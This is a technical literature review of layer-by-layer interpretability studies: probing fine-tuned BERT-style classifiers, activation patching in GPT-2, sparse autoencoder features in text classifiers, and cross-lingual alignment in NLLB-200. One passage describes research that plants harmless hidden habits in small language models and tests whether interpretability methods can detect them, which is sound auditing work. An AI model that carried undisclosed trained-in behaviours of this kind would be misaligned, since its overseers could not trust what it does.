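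Pretrained BERT already arranges texts so that a simple classifier can separate most positive sentences from negative ones. Fine-tuning on SST-2 therefore mostly sharpens an existing distinction. Pretrained BERT separates the inference classes much less well. MNLI accuracy was 56.4% when only the output stage was trained, 82.0% when the last three layers were also trained, and 84.2% when all layers were. Both 24-layer models did slightly better on SST-2 when the researchers froze 12 to 16 layers than when they trained every layer.

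### Grammar in the upper layers

Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021), in *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, probed each layer's word vectors for parts of speech, short phrases and semantic tags, and found more forgetting than Merchant and colleagues did. In most fine-tuned versions of BERT, accuracy stayed at its original level up to layer 9 and then fell, with a marked drop in the model fine-tuned for sentiment. After fine-tuning on MNLI, the decline began earlier, between layers 5 and 7. In RoBERTa and XLNet it began around layer 5, and in the worst cases accuracy fell by more than 35% in RoBERTa and more than 70% in XLNet.

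Durrani and colleagues' results fit a loss of linguistic knowledge in the upper layers better than the move to the lower layers that they described. No layer of the fine-tuned RoBERTa or XLNet matched the accuracy from before fine-tuning, so the lower layers did not gain what the upper ones lost. The neurons most useful for finding phrases became more concentrated in the lower layers, but this would happen even if the lower neurons stayed the same, because they would rise in the ranking as upper neurons became less useful.

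Durrani and colleagues also removed half the layers from each model. On SST-2, RoBERTa scored 92.2% with all its layers, 92.0% without the top six and 83.7% without the bottom six. BERT's corresponding scores were 92.4%, 90.3% and 88.1%. They attributed RoBERTa's larger loss to the linguistic knowledge in its lower layers. But removing those layers also feeds plain word vectors into layer 7, which received processed vectors throughout pretraining, and this mismatch could cause much of the loss whatever the lower layers encode.

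Linguistic information remained in the upper layers after fine-tuning on three tasks that compare the meanings of two sentences, but faded after fine-tuning on sentiment classification, question-answer matching and MNLI. Durrani and colleagues suggested that the first three tasks depend more on linguistic knowledge. Those three also have less training data. Behrendt and colleagues list 2,500 to 5,750 training examples for each, compared with 67,000 to 393,000 for each of the others.

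Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022), in *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models*, separated the effect of the fine-tuning task from the effect of the amount of data. They fine-tuned BERT on samples of different sizes, then trained a probe to detect whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped. Before fine-tuning, the probe scored 83.23% at layer 12. The table gives the change from that score after fine-tuning, in percentage points. In QQP, one of the fine-tuning tasks, the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing.

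| Task | Full training set | Change with full set | 7,000 examples | 2,500 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 364,000 | −29.12 | −5.70 | −1.81 | −3.00 |
| MNLI | 393,000 | −19.52 | −8.84 | −6.44 | −3.14 |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | −5.77 | −4.87 | −3.40 | −3.20 |
| CoLA | 8,500 | +6.22 | +6.09 | +5.56 | +4.85 |

When the model was fine-tuned on all of QQP, the probe did little better than guessing. With 2,500 or 1,000 examples, the probe's score fell by no more than three points. At layer 2, fine-tuning on any of the tasks changed the score by no more than about two points. When Mehrafarin and colleagues used the same number of weight updates for each QQP sample size, top-layer accuracy differed by less than two points between sizes. The length of training therefore seems to matter more than the variety of the examples.

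The task still has an effect, since fine-tuning on CoLA improved the detection of swapped words at every sample size, as one would expect from training on grammaticality. The large drop after fine-tuning on MNLI limits Merchant and colleagues' conclusion that linguistic information survives. Their probes mostly labelled words and phrases, whereas this one classified the word order of a whole sentence at a single layer.

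### Sentiment errors at each layer

Sun and colleagues attached the output layer to each of BERT's layers in turn, fine-tuned each resulting classifier, and measured its errors on 25,000 IMDb film reviews. Araci (2019) did a similar experiment in *FinBERT* with sentences from financial news labelled positive, negative or neutral. Sun and colleagues number the layers from 0 and Araci from 1, so the table lists them as stages.

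| Stage | IMDb test error (%) | Financial news accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.07 | 76 |
| 2 | 9.81 | 78 |
| 3 | 9.29 | 76 |
| 4 | 8.66 | 80 |
| 5 | 7.83 | 80 |
| 6 | 6.83 | 82 |
| 7 | 6.83 | 82 |
| 8 | 6.41 | 83 |
| 9 | 6.04 | 84 |
| 10 | 5.70 | 83 |
| 11 | 5.46 | 84 |
| 12 | 5.42 | 86 |

On IMDb, three quarters of the improvement comes by the sixth stage. The last two stages differ by about ten misclassified reviews. Joining the vectors from all 12 layers gave an error of 5.44%, no better than the top layer alone.

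The table doesn't isolate how much sentiment information each layer contains, because classifiers attached to later stages also have more trained layers beneath them. The classifier at stage 12 has twelve, nine more than the one at stage 3. With about 7 million weights per layer, according to Lee and colleagues, it has over 60 million more weights to adapt. Araci noted of the financial results that a classifier on a higher layer is part of a larger and possibly more powerful model, and also suggested that the lower layers may be harder to adapt to the task.

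Higher layers cannot add information about the review, so they can only gather what is relevant at the special token's position, in a form the output layer can use. At stage 1, the special token collects a weighted sum of contributions, each depending on one word and its position. This is enough to register many words of praise and complaint, which may be why accuracy is already 89%. With a second stage, the vector at "good" can incorporate "not" before the special token collects it.

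The number of trained layers is probably not the whole explanation. Lee and colleagues trained three layers on top of nine frozen ones, which raised BERT's error on SST-2 by about a quarter, from 7.3% to 9.2%. Sun and colleagues' stage 3 classifier also had three trained layers, but they were directly on top of the word vectors, and its error on IMDb was about 70% higher than the full model's. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ, but it suggests that frozen pretrained layers also help accuracy.

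Araci's test with frozen layers is harder to interpret. Training only the output layer gave 52% accuracy, below the 59% that labeling every sentence neutral would give. Lee and colleagues got much better results from a frozen BERT on SST-2, so Araci's output layer may have learned too little. Fine-tuning the top encoder layer as well raised accuracy to 81%.

A cleaner experiment would fine-tune one complete model, freeze it, and train the same kind of linear probe to predict the label from each layer's vectors. Because the size of the trained model would be constant, any difference in probe accuracy between layers would come from the vectors.

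### Activation patching for sentiment in GPT-2

Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, used activation patching to try to trace how GPT-2 computes sentiment. The model predicts the next word and has 117 million parameters and 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11. Hatua did not fine-tune it, and instead classified sentiment with a linear probe on the last layer. The probe was 95% accurate on held-out data.

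Each test used two sentences that differed in a word or phrase, such as "The movie was good" and "The movie was not good". Hatua copied activations from one run into the other, one layer at a time, and measured the change in the probe's sentiment probability.

The first tests swapped a positive word for a negative one and patched the vector at that word. The effect was strongest in layers 0 to 3 and peaked at layer 0. Across 2,000 sentence pairs, patching the sentiment word had a larger effect than patching other words, by 0.147 on average. The effect varied much less between contexts in the early layers (0.038) than in layers 4 to 11 (0.356). Hatua concluded that the early layers detect the sentiment of single words. Later layers may still use those words' sentiment, since the effect there could be weaker because attention has already copied it to other positions.

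To test the effects of context, Hatua built 8,000 pairs involving negation, sarcasm, intensifiers and other changes. The results did not show the expected peak in layers 4 to 8 or the expected reliance of different kinds of context on different layers. Simple negation and sarcasm had their largest effects at layer 11, while double negation peaked at layer 1. No kind of context peaked in layers 4 to 7, but those layers still accounted for 39% of the total effect, compared with 46% for layers 8 to 11 and 15% for layers 0 to 3.

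Hatua also rejected a third hypothesis, called distributed processing, but defined it in two opposite ways. In the methods section, it means that effects will concentrate in particular layers, while in the results section it means that they will spread across layers. The effects were concentrated in late layers, which supports the first version and contradicts the second.

The study's counts also conflict. It describes 14 kinds of context but reports results for 15, and it lists one of them, the contrast between conditional and actual statements, as peaking both early and late. It also reports that layers 9, 10 and 11 are the three most important for 13 kinds, but it lists seven kinds as peaking in layers 0 to 2, which would leave at most eight that could have those three layers as their most important.

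A more serious problem is that the context tests include simple word swaps, such as "incredible" for "abysmal". These peaked at layer 11, but the same type of swap peaked at layer 0 in the first tests. So where the peak falls may depend more on how Hatua applied the patch than on whether the sentiment came from a word or its context.

Hatua does not specify which positions the context tests patched. Replacing a layer's output at every position would make all later layers compute exactly what they compute for the other sentence, so patching any layer would have the same effect. Replacing it only at the position the probe reads would favour the last layers, because the least computation remains between them and the probe. Adding "not" also shifts the following words by one position, and Hatua does not explain how the tests matched them across the two sentences.

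The 8,000 pairs include roughly 570 for each kind of context, which is plenty for estimating an average effect. But Hatua made the pairs by substituting words and phrases, so they may be less varied than one would expect from 8,000 pairs. The 1,000 cases described as the word-level dataset cover negation, sarcasm and other context effects, so it is unclear how the word-level tests used them. The only control was patching words without sentiment. Patching between two sentences with the same sentiment would have shown how much the replacement itself disturbs the probe.

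There is reasonable evidence that early layers carry the sentiment of single words at those words' positions. The claim that negation enters mainly in layers 8 to 11 needs to be tested again with specified positions and better controls.

### Labels in the middle layers of large language models

In larger language models, probes can usually detect the label before the last layer. In *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) probed every layer of Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. On three sets of film reviews, the best probes reached about 90% accuracy in the middle layers and were up to 14% more accurate than prompting the model for an answer. Part of this advantage probably comes from training each probe on roughly 7,000 to 8,500 labelled reviews.

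Poor answers can also arise late in the model. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten minimal prompts with ten that stated the task and the possible labels. With the more probable label word taken as the answer, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 69.2% on SST-2 with the minimal prompts and 85.4% with the detailed ones. But linear probes suggested that the choice of prompt barely changed the internal representations, and that the problems emerged mainly in the final layers. The correct label can therefore be readable from the model's internal representations even when the model outputs the wrong word.

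*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) supports the advantage of earlier layers on a broader set of tasks, using more than 54,000 probing evaluations of language models. Some intermediate layers beat the last layer in every model. The best fixed choice was about 60% of the way up, using vectors taken after a normalisation step inside the layer, and it beat the usual final output by an average of 2.44 percentage points. Some of that gain comes from the choice of vector within the layer rather than from depth.

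The best depth for detecting emotions is less settled. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) tested five depths and found the highest accuracy halfway up a Llama model and three quarters of the way up a Qwen model. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025), the emotion signal peaked by layer 10 of 16 in a small Llama model. But Di Palma and colleagues found emotions easier to detect in early layers. The studies used different texts and ways of combining token vectors, so they do not establish a common layer for detecting emotions.

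Results vary even more at layer 0. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* reports chance accuracy there, about 14% for seven classes, because the vector carries no information from the rest of the text. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) reports 81% to 89% for sentiment at layer 0 of four diffusion language models. A probe that combines the vectors of all the words can already detect "awful" or "wonderful" at that layer. In Dream, one of the four models, sentiment accuracy rose from 88.5% at layer 0 to 97.6% at layer 13. Topic became easiest to read later, at layer 23 of 28.

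Sometimes the label appears in the input text. *Probe, Don't Prompt* (2026) trained probes to identify which news source a question referred to, and probes on the first layers did better than those on the middle layers. The paper attributes this to the source's name appearing in the question, and uses simple text matching as a control. For sentiment, a word-counting classifier could be the control, showing how much of the accuracy at layer 0 comes from vocabulary alone.

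## Features found by sparse autoencoders in text classifiers

A probe can show that a layer separates sports news from business news, but not whether the classifier detected match scores, team names or something else. Examining single units rarely shows this either, because many respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is meant to split a layer's vector into more specific parts without a predefined list of concepts. Studies from 2025 and 2026 applied the method to text classifiers and found many features that people can interpret, some of which affect the predicted label. Only a few experiments compared layers.

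### Polysemanticity and superposition

A unit is polysemantic if it responds to unrelated things. The proposed cause is superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has units. Under this hypothesis, the network gives each concept its own direction in the space of possible vectors, and the directions overlap because there are too many for all of them to be at right angles. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) traces the hypothesis to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues.

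Suppose a layer has two units and represents three concepts:

| Concept | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sport | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Business | 0.5 | −0.87 |
| War | −1 | 0 |

Unit 1 has the same value for sport and business, so it looks polysemantic, but the directions still separate the concepts. To measure how much a text is about sport, one multiplies the text's vector by the sport direction, unit by unit, and adds the results. A text purely about sport scores 1 for sport and −0.5 for each of the other two concepts, so the reading is exact if negative scores count as zero.

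A text about the business of sport has the vector (1, 0), the sum of the sport and business directions. It scores 0.5 for each concept, half the full score. If a text contains all three concepts, their directions cancel to (0, 0) and none of them can be detected. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts occur together, a condition called sparsity.

A layer can have polysemantic units without using superposition. If a layer had two units and represented only two concepts, at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), unit 1 would respond to both even though each concept could have had its own unit. Training may not have favored aligning concepts with single units. That would also fit the finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues that random directions in BERT looked as meaningful as single units.

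### From a vector to a list of described features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the vectors of a finished model. Its encoder and decoder are unrelated to those of a translation system:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the layer's vector, z is a longer list of feature values, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. The function σ usually replaces negative values with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

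‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises active features. In the example above, an autoencoder that uses the three concept directions and no biases encodes the pure sport text as z = (1, 0, 0) and reconstructs it exactly. It encodes the text about the business of sport as (0.5, 0.5, 0) and reconstructs it as (0.5, 0) instead of (1, 0), a squared error of 0.25. A larger λ produces fewer or weaker features and usually more error. TopK autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the k largest feature values.

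This training doesn't require a feature to match a human concept, so someone still has to work out what each feature responds to. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a language model for this. For each feature, they chose ten documents from across its range of values, including some where it was inactive, and marked the words that activated it. The language model used these to write a description of up to 20 words. Then, given only the description and 50 documents, it predicted how strongly each document activated the feature. Each description's score is the rank correlation between the predicted and true values.

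Choosing documents from the whole range avoids relying only on extreme examples, a weakness of the concepts that Na and colleagues assigned to convolutional units. But the descriptions tend to be too broad. If a feature responds to "Tom" only after "Hello", and "Tom" appears nowhere else in the corpus, the description "the word Tom" can get a perfect score. In an informal check, Dugan and colleagues had language models turn some descriptions into search patterns. About half matched their features almost perfectly, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

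They also asked a language model to rewrite documents to remove one described property, and compared the resulting change in the detector's output with the effect of setting the feature with that description to zero. The correlation was 0.69 to 0.81 for academic peer reviews but 0.36 to 0.62 for general text, where a description is therefore only a rough guide to what a feature does.

### ClassifSAE and the classifier's own decisions

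Researchers usually train autoencoders on large general collections of text. Le Bail and colleagues designed ClassifSAE to train on the classification dataset alone, which contained between 12,000 and 120,000 texts. It takes one vector from each text, either at BERT's special position or, in models that read from left to right, at the last token before the label. The loss has three terms:

L = 0.01 L_reconstruction + L_class + 0.01 L_sparse

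The reconstruction term is the same as in a TopK autoencoder with ten active features. The class term trains a linear classifier on a chosen subset of the features to reproduce the label that the language model predicted, including its mistakes. This pushes information relevant to the label into the subset. The last term penalises a feature for being active on more than 10% of the texts in a batch. In a batch of 500, every non-zero value outside the feature's top 50 adds to the loss. Without this term, some features were active on a large share of the dataset and correlated with each other.

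Le Bail and colleagues tested seven models, from BERT with 110 million parameters to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They fine-tuned five and adapted Mistral and Llama by training prompt vectors while keeping the weights fixed. The models classified topics in AG News, sentiment in IMDB and one set of tweets, and offensive language in another set of tweets. They took vectors from the second-to-last layer of the left-to-right models and the last encoder layer of BERT and DeBERTa, because these layers represent the text as a whole.

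Each method extracted 20 concepts. Independent component analysis (ICA) searches for statistically independent directions. ConceptSHAP learns concepts that preserve the model's predictions, and HI-Concept also trains them so that removing them changes the prediction. The fourth baseline was an ordinary TopK autoencoder, with a probe to select the relevant features.

Recovery accuracy is the share of texts whose predicted label stays the same when the reconstruction replaces the original vector. To measure causal influence, the researchers set one feature to zero and counted how often the label changed among the texts that activated it. If a feature is active on 100 of 1,000 texts and removing it changes 14 labels, it scores 14% rather than 1.4%. To assess interpretability, they used a separate sentence encoder to measure how similar the texts that activate a feature are to each other. This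 score is standardised so that 0 is the average similarity of two texts in the dataset.

Averaged over the seven models and four datasets, the results were:

| Method | Recovery accuracy (%) | Labels changed (%) | Similarity | Texts activating a feature (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 98.2 | 3.1 | 0.02 | 100 |
| ConceptSHAP | 94.8 | 3.4 | 0.28 | 31.9 |
| HI-Concept | 99.2 | 21.0 | 0.12 | 50.5 |
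| TopK autoencoder | 94.9 | 6.9 | 0.19 | 30.1 |
| ClassifSAE | 96.9 | 13.4 | 0.41 | 9.3 |

The texts that activated each feature were most similar to one another for ClassifSAE. HI-Concept's features had the most influence on the label, as expected from a method trained for influence. ClassifSAE also trained much faster. For Llama on AG News, it took 14 minutes, compared with 84 for HI-Concept.

The advantage in similarity comes partly from the penalty, which limits most features to about a tenth of the texts. On AG News, which has four equally large classes, a feature active on a tenth of the articles can be limited to one topic, whereas a feature active on half of them must cover at least two. A fairer test would compare features that are active on the same number of texts. In Le Bail and colleagues' detailed results, another method had a higher similarity than ClassifSAE in six of the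 28 cases, although they write that ClassifSAE had the highest for every model and task. Three of the six were on IMDB, where every method had an unstandardised score between 0.29 and 0.31.

In GPT-J, zeroing a ClassifSAE feature changed 24% of the predicted labels on AG News but only 2% on IMDB. The IMDB features may still matter, since several of them could encode the same sentiment.

Recovery accuracy is also a lenient test of reconstruction, because with two classes a reconstruction can preserve the label while losing almost everything else in the vector. And because the class term has a hundred times the weight of the reconstruction term, the features may be better evidence of what separates the labels than of what else the layer encodes.

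The researchers varied the size of the autoencoder from 512 to 4,096 features on Pythia-1B and AG News. The scores stayed competitive at every size, and larger autoencoders found more influential features when the class term was present. These results do not show whether the larger autoencoders found the same concepts or split them into narrower ones. They also do not show whether a different random seed would produce the same features, because every run used the same one. Matching features between separately trained autoencoders, as Bau and colleagues did with neurons, would test this.

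Features can suggest why a classifier chose the wrong label. Pythia-1B classified an article about Lithuania's Olympic basketball win over the United States as world news. Of the three active features, two were associated with sport, and the third responded strongly to "(AFP) AFP", the name of a news agency that often appears in world news. Le Bail and colleagues concluded that the third feature caused the error. This explanation is plausible, and deleting the agency's name from the article would test it.

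### Linking features to errors with SAEfarer

Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, built SAEfarer, a tool for finding such features among thousands. They trained an autoencoder with 6,144 features on a BERT model that classifies AG News articles. The autoencoder reads the vector at every token, so it can link a feature to particular words, and it allows eight active features per token. The researchers do not say which layer they used.

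For each feature, SAEfarer collects the articles in which at least one token activates it, then tabulates their true and predicted classes. Someone who wants to know why the model mistakes technology stories for business stories can rank the features by how often the model makes that error in the articles that activate them. If a feature is active in 200 articles and the model makes the error in 30 of them, the feature scores 15%.

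One feature responded to sports statistics, and when it was active, the model nearly always classified the article correctly as sport. Another was active when the model mislabelled science and technology stories as business. Other features responded to hostages, to Nintendo consoles and to the first number in a match score.

The ranking treats weak and strong activations alike, although they can mean different things. One feature responded to nuclear weapons at its highest values but seemed to respond to international conflict in general at lower values. A feature for the Space Shuttle was weakly active on "shuttled" in a story unrelated to space.

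Kerrigan and colleagues tried the tool with five doctoral students who already knew about sparse autoencoders. Each spent 30 minutes exploring the news classifier. They found the rankings helpful and gave the tool an average usability score of 79 out of 100. But some features made no sense to them, or did not respond as expected to sentences they typed in. For some apparent errors, the students could not tell from the short extracts whether the model or the official label was wrong.

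The trial shows that people with this background can use the tool, but not that it helped them understand the classifier better, because there was no comparison group and no known answer to find. The researchers also acknowledge that their rankings are only correlational. Reports on a software company's profits are hard to classify, so a feature that is active on them may indicate difficult articles without causing the errors. Zeroing the feature, as Le Bail and colleagues did with theirs, would show how many of the errors depend on it.

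### Autoencoder features compared with linear probes

Accuracy alone is little reason to train an autoencoder. According to Dugan and colleagues, earlier comparisons found that linear classifiers on autoencoder features perform about as well as linear probes on the original vectors, but no better.

Dugan and colleagues' own results might seem to contradict this. They fine-tuned Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters, to distinguish AI-written from human-written text. They then trained linear classifiers on autoencoder features from four layers of both the original and the fine-tuned model. The F1 scores, in per cent, were:

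| Detector | Texts like the training data | Texts from other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Gemma 2 | 98.0 | 75.2 |
| Features of fine-tuned Gemma 2 | 97.5 | 76.1 |
| Features of original Gemma 2 | 91.4 | 88.9 |

On texts from other sources, autoencoder features from the original model beat the fine-tuned detector by almost 14 points. But the comparison included no linear probe on the original model's vectors, so the advantage may come from avoiding fine-tuning rather than from the autoencoder. Dugan and colleagues suggest that the original model had already learned linearly separable signs of AI-written text.

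Keeping only features with a description score above 0.7 lowered the original model's result on other sources from 88.9% to 80.9%. When the researchers first trained the autoencoders further on text from the task, the result stayed at 92.2% under the same restriction.

The features are more useful for checking what a detector relies on. In a detector of AI-written peer reviews, one of the strongest features responded to double colons after bold headings. It was active in 11 human reviews and more than 54,000 written by GPT-4o. A probe can use the same formatting quirk without revealing it.

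### Results at different layers

Le Bail and colleagues trained a separate ClassifSAE at every layer of two classifiers, Pythia-1B on AG News and GPT-J on offensive tweets. Recovery accuracy fell towards the lower layers in both and also dipped slightly in the middle of GPT-J. The similarity of texts that share a feature generally improved in the upper layers, but it also rose slightly in the lowest layers of Pythia and had peaks in the middle of GPT-J.

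Lower layers may contain interpretable features even though recovery accuracy falls there. ClassifSAE reads the vector at only one position, and in the lower layers attention has moved little information from the rest of the text to that position. A feature for match scores could already exist at the position of the score, where ClassifSAE would miss it. An autoencoder that reads every token, like the one in SAEfarer, could find it.

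Dugan and colleagues trained autoencoders on every token at four depths. They did not report detection accuracy for each layer, but they did report how many features were active on average and how much of the vectors' variance the reconstruction missed:

| Layer | Original model: active features | Variance missed (%) | Fine-tuned model: active features | Variance missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
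| 7 | 48.7 | 11.3 | 40.2 | 3.7 |
| 13 | 67.8 | 15.5 | 24.0 | 3.4 |
| 17 | 66.6 | 13.5 | 16.0 | 3.8 |
| 22 | 74.0 | 13.8 | 7.2 | 5.2 |

After fine-tuning, the autoencoder needed far fewer features to reconstruct the upper layers' vectors well. The two detectors of peer reviews followed the same pattern. This fits Matton and de Oliveira's finding that single neurons in BERT became much more predictive after fine-tuning. The upper layers of a fine-tuned classifier seem to encode fewer distinctions, though this does not make each feature easier to understand. The original model's features had a larger reconstruction error but did better on new sources, so low error does not identify the more useful features.

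The results of other interpretability methods also depend on the layer. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained small language models to have harmless habits, such as favouring Italian food or mentioning submarines in military contexts, and tested whether interpretability methods could uncover them. In one 16-layer model with the submarine habit, they applied the logit lens to the difference between the model's vectors and those from before this training. Words related to the habit received 0.04% of the probability at layer 7, 0.3% at layer 14 and 69% at layer 15.

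No layer was best for every method and habit. Adding the difference between the two models' vectors during text generation revealed the Italian food habit better at layer 7, but the submarine habit better at later layers. Activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's vectors, worked at both layers 7 and 14, though one layer was often much better than the other, with no consistent pattern. The main results use the best layer for each model, so a method can score high there and still fail at another layer.

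Szablewski and colleagues studied language models with planted habits rather than classifiers, so the layers that worked best in their study may not be the best ones in classifiers. They also tried sparse autoencoders, at layer 22 of a 26-layer model. On prompts unrelated to the habits, only one of twelve trained models had a larger share of relevant features than the researchers' estimate of noise. They used an existing autoencoder and existing feature descriptions at a single layer, so the weak result could come from the layer, the autoencoder or the descriptions.

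## Shared meaning across languages in a 200-language translation model

A multilingual translation system can use one encoder for all source languages. The decoder may have to produce the same Spanish sentence from "The soup was not good." and from "Die Suppe war nicht gut.", so training could make the encoder's vectors for the two sentences more alike with each layer. The layer where they match best would then be a good place to look for meaning that doesn't depend on the language. In experiments on two large systems, similarity between languages rose through most of the encoder but never became complete. Most of the evidence comes from NLLB-200, which Meta released in 2022 to translate between 200 languages.

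### Sentence vectors in 103 languages

In an early study, *Investigating Multilingual NMT Representations at Scale*, Kudugunta, Bapna and colleagues (2019) examined a Transformer with 375 million parameters. Google had trained it on more than 25 billion sentence pairs, each pairing English with one of 102 other languages. To compare the languages, they took nearly 3,000 sentences that existed in all of them. At each layer, they averaged the token vectors to get one vector per sentence in each language, then used SVCCA to measure how similar the languages' vectors were.

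When the system translated into English, the representations of the source languages became more similar from the word vectors to the top of the encoder, where they were still "far from perfectly aligned". When it translated from English, the vectors for the same English sentence differed more and more between target languages towards the top. The system puts a token for the target language in front of the source sentence, so the encoder can start adapting to the target. When the researchers compared single tokens instead of sentence averages, English diverged in the same way except at the top layer, so the result for that layer depends on the method.

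SVCCA is a lenient test of shared meaning because it ignores rotations. If the Swahili vectors were a rotated copy of the German ones, the score would be 1, but a decoder that could translate from one set could not translate from the other. Unrelated vectors also score above 0. With 3,000 sentences and 1,000 directions, the average squared correlation between two sets of random vectors would be about a third. This baseline can vary between layers because SVCCA can keep a different number of directions in each.

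Comparisons within a layer avoid the problem of a shifting baseline. They show that languages cluster by family, and that the clusters depend less on script at the top of the encoder. These are the three nearest languages to four source languages:

| Source language | Nearest by word vectors | Nearest at the top encoder layer |
|---|---|---|
| Yiddish | Lao, German, Thai | German, Norwegian, Danish |
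| Urdu | Punjabi, Sindhi, Pashto | Hindi, Punjabi, Bengali |
| Basque | Indonesian, Javanese, Portuguese | Portuguese, Spanish, Galician |
| Spanish | Catalan, Galician, Portuguese | Catalan, Portuguese, Galician |

Yiddish is a Germanic language written in Hebrew script, and by the top layer its nearest neighbours are Germanic languages written in Roman script. Basque has no known relatives, and its neighbours in the top layer are languages spoken nearby. This may reflect borrowed words. It may also reflect shared topics, since the training text came from the web and people in neighbouring regions may write about the same things. Kudugunta and colleagues raised that possibility for Sinhala, which is related to Hindi but was closest to Tamil, the other main language of Sri Lanka. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) notes that earlier work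 had not measured how large such effects are for each language.

Kudugunta and colleagues also fine-tuned the system on single language pairs. As in BERT, the upper layers changed most and the word vectors barely changed. Languages with a lot of training data kept their representations, and the languages whose vectors changed most also lost the most translation quality.

### Core vocabulary in NLLB-200

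Mathewson (2026), in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, compared words instead of sentences. He used the 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200 and numbered its 12 encoder layers from 0 to 11, with layer 0 being the output of the first processing stage. The words expressed 101 concepts from the Swadesh list, a set of basic meanings such as "water", "night" and "louse" that linguists use to compare languages because words for them are rarely borrowed.

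Mathewson placed each word from 135 languages in the same English sentence, "I saw a … near the river", so the German input contained "Wasser" among English words. He then averaged the vectors of the word's own tokens and compared languages by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The value is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A concept's alignment is the average value over all 9,045 pairs of languages.

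High cosines can be misleading because the vectors of a Transformer layer often share a large component. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but subtracting the shared (10, 0) leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. Mathewson therefore subtracted the overall mean and removed the three directions with the most variance. At the last layer, the corrected alignment averaged 0.58 and ranged from 0.12 for "louse" to 0.91 for "night". Words for people averaged 0.77 and pronouns 0.45.

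He also divided the average distance between different concepts by the average distance between words for the same concept, where distance is 1 minus the cosine. The ratio at the last layer was 2.25, as it would be if "water" were 0.20 from "agua" and 0.45 from "fuego" (fire). It rose to 2.69 when he subtracted each language's average vector from its word vectors.

The English sentence accounts for much of this apparent neutrality. When Mathewson gave the encoder each word alone, the ratio was only 1.15, close to the 1.01 expected by chance. Differences between languages made up 25.7% of the variance, compared with 3.8% inside the English sentence. Subtracting each language's average raised the ratio to 2.46, so the shared structure exists without the English sentence, but a large offset for each language hides it. An analyst can recover this structure by removing the offset, but the decoder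 receives the vectors with the offset included, so the corrected ratio doesn't show what the decoder uses.

### Spelling and related languages

Words can also align because they look alike. "Telephone" and "coffee" have similar forms in many languages and may share tokens. In 39 of the languages, 60 modern international words had an uncorrected alignment of 0.89, compared with 0.80 for the Swadesh list, and their spellings were twice as similar.

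For the Swadesh list, the average similarity of a concept's spellings across 92 languages in Latin script accounted for only 1.2% of the variance in alignment, and a rough measure of similarity in sound accounted for almost none. The remaining 98% can't all be attributed to meaning, as it was in the first version of the paper, because it also includes the effects of word frequency, grammar, ambiguity and noise. Nearly all the spellings on the list are also dissimilar, so spelling similarity varies too little to explain much. Pairs of languages with different scripts provide better evidence. In these pairs, subtracting the language averages improved the ratio 2.27-fold for words given alone, even though the words had no letters in common.

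Concrete Swadesh nouns aligned better than other concrete nouns with equally dissimilar spellings (0.83 versus 0.78, Cohen's d = 0.45). But the Swadesh nouns also averaged fewer tokens per word, 1.73 compared with 2.21, and once Mathewson controlled for this, being on the Swadesh list made no significant difference. The advantage of "universal" concepts may therefore come from how the system splits words into tokens.

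To test the influence of relatedness, he compared the distance between languages in NLLB with the difference in sound between their basic words. The rank correlation was only 0.13 over all pairs of 88 languages. It was 0.65 within subfamilies such as Romance or Bantu, 0.57 for related languages with different scripts, and 0.04 between unrelated families. These results show that NLLB's encoder places related languages closer together, as in Kudugunta and colleagues' clusters. But relatedness cannot explain most of the alignment, because 82% of the pairs come from different families.

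The most convincing test of meaning uses pairs of concepts that some languages express with the same word, such as "bark" and "skin". Pairs that share a word in at least three language families had an average cosine similarity of 0.37 within a language, compared with 0.29 for pairs that share a word in no language in the database. The difference is 1.4 standard deviations, and it stayed almost the same when Mathewson counted only languages that use different words for the two concepts.

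The evidence that NLLB preserves relations between concepts is also weaker than the first version of the paper suggested. That version relied on the direction from one concept to another, such as from "man" to "woman", being similar in all the languages. Over 22 pairs, the average similarity to the shared direction was 0.84. But seven of the pairs were unrelated, such as "tree" and "red", and they scored 0.86, slightly higher than the related ones. Any two concepts that lie far apart will have a stable direction between them. After Mathewson removed the averages for each language and each concept, the remaining deviations still moved together for related pairs, with an average cosine of 0.17, but not for unrelated ones.

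### Alignment from layer 0 to layer 11

Mathewson measured alignment at every encoder layer for the 39 languages. The average cosine similarity was 0.35 at layer 0, rose sharply around layer 1, peaked at 0.86 at layer 10 and fell to 0.80 at layer 11. The March 2026 version of the paper described a steady rise to the final layer, but a revised version reports the peak.

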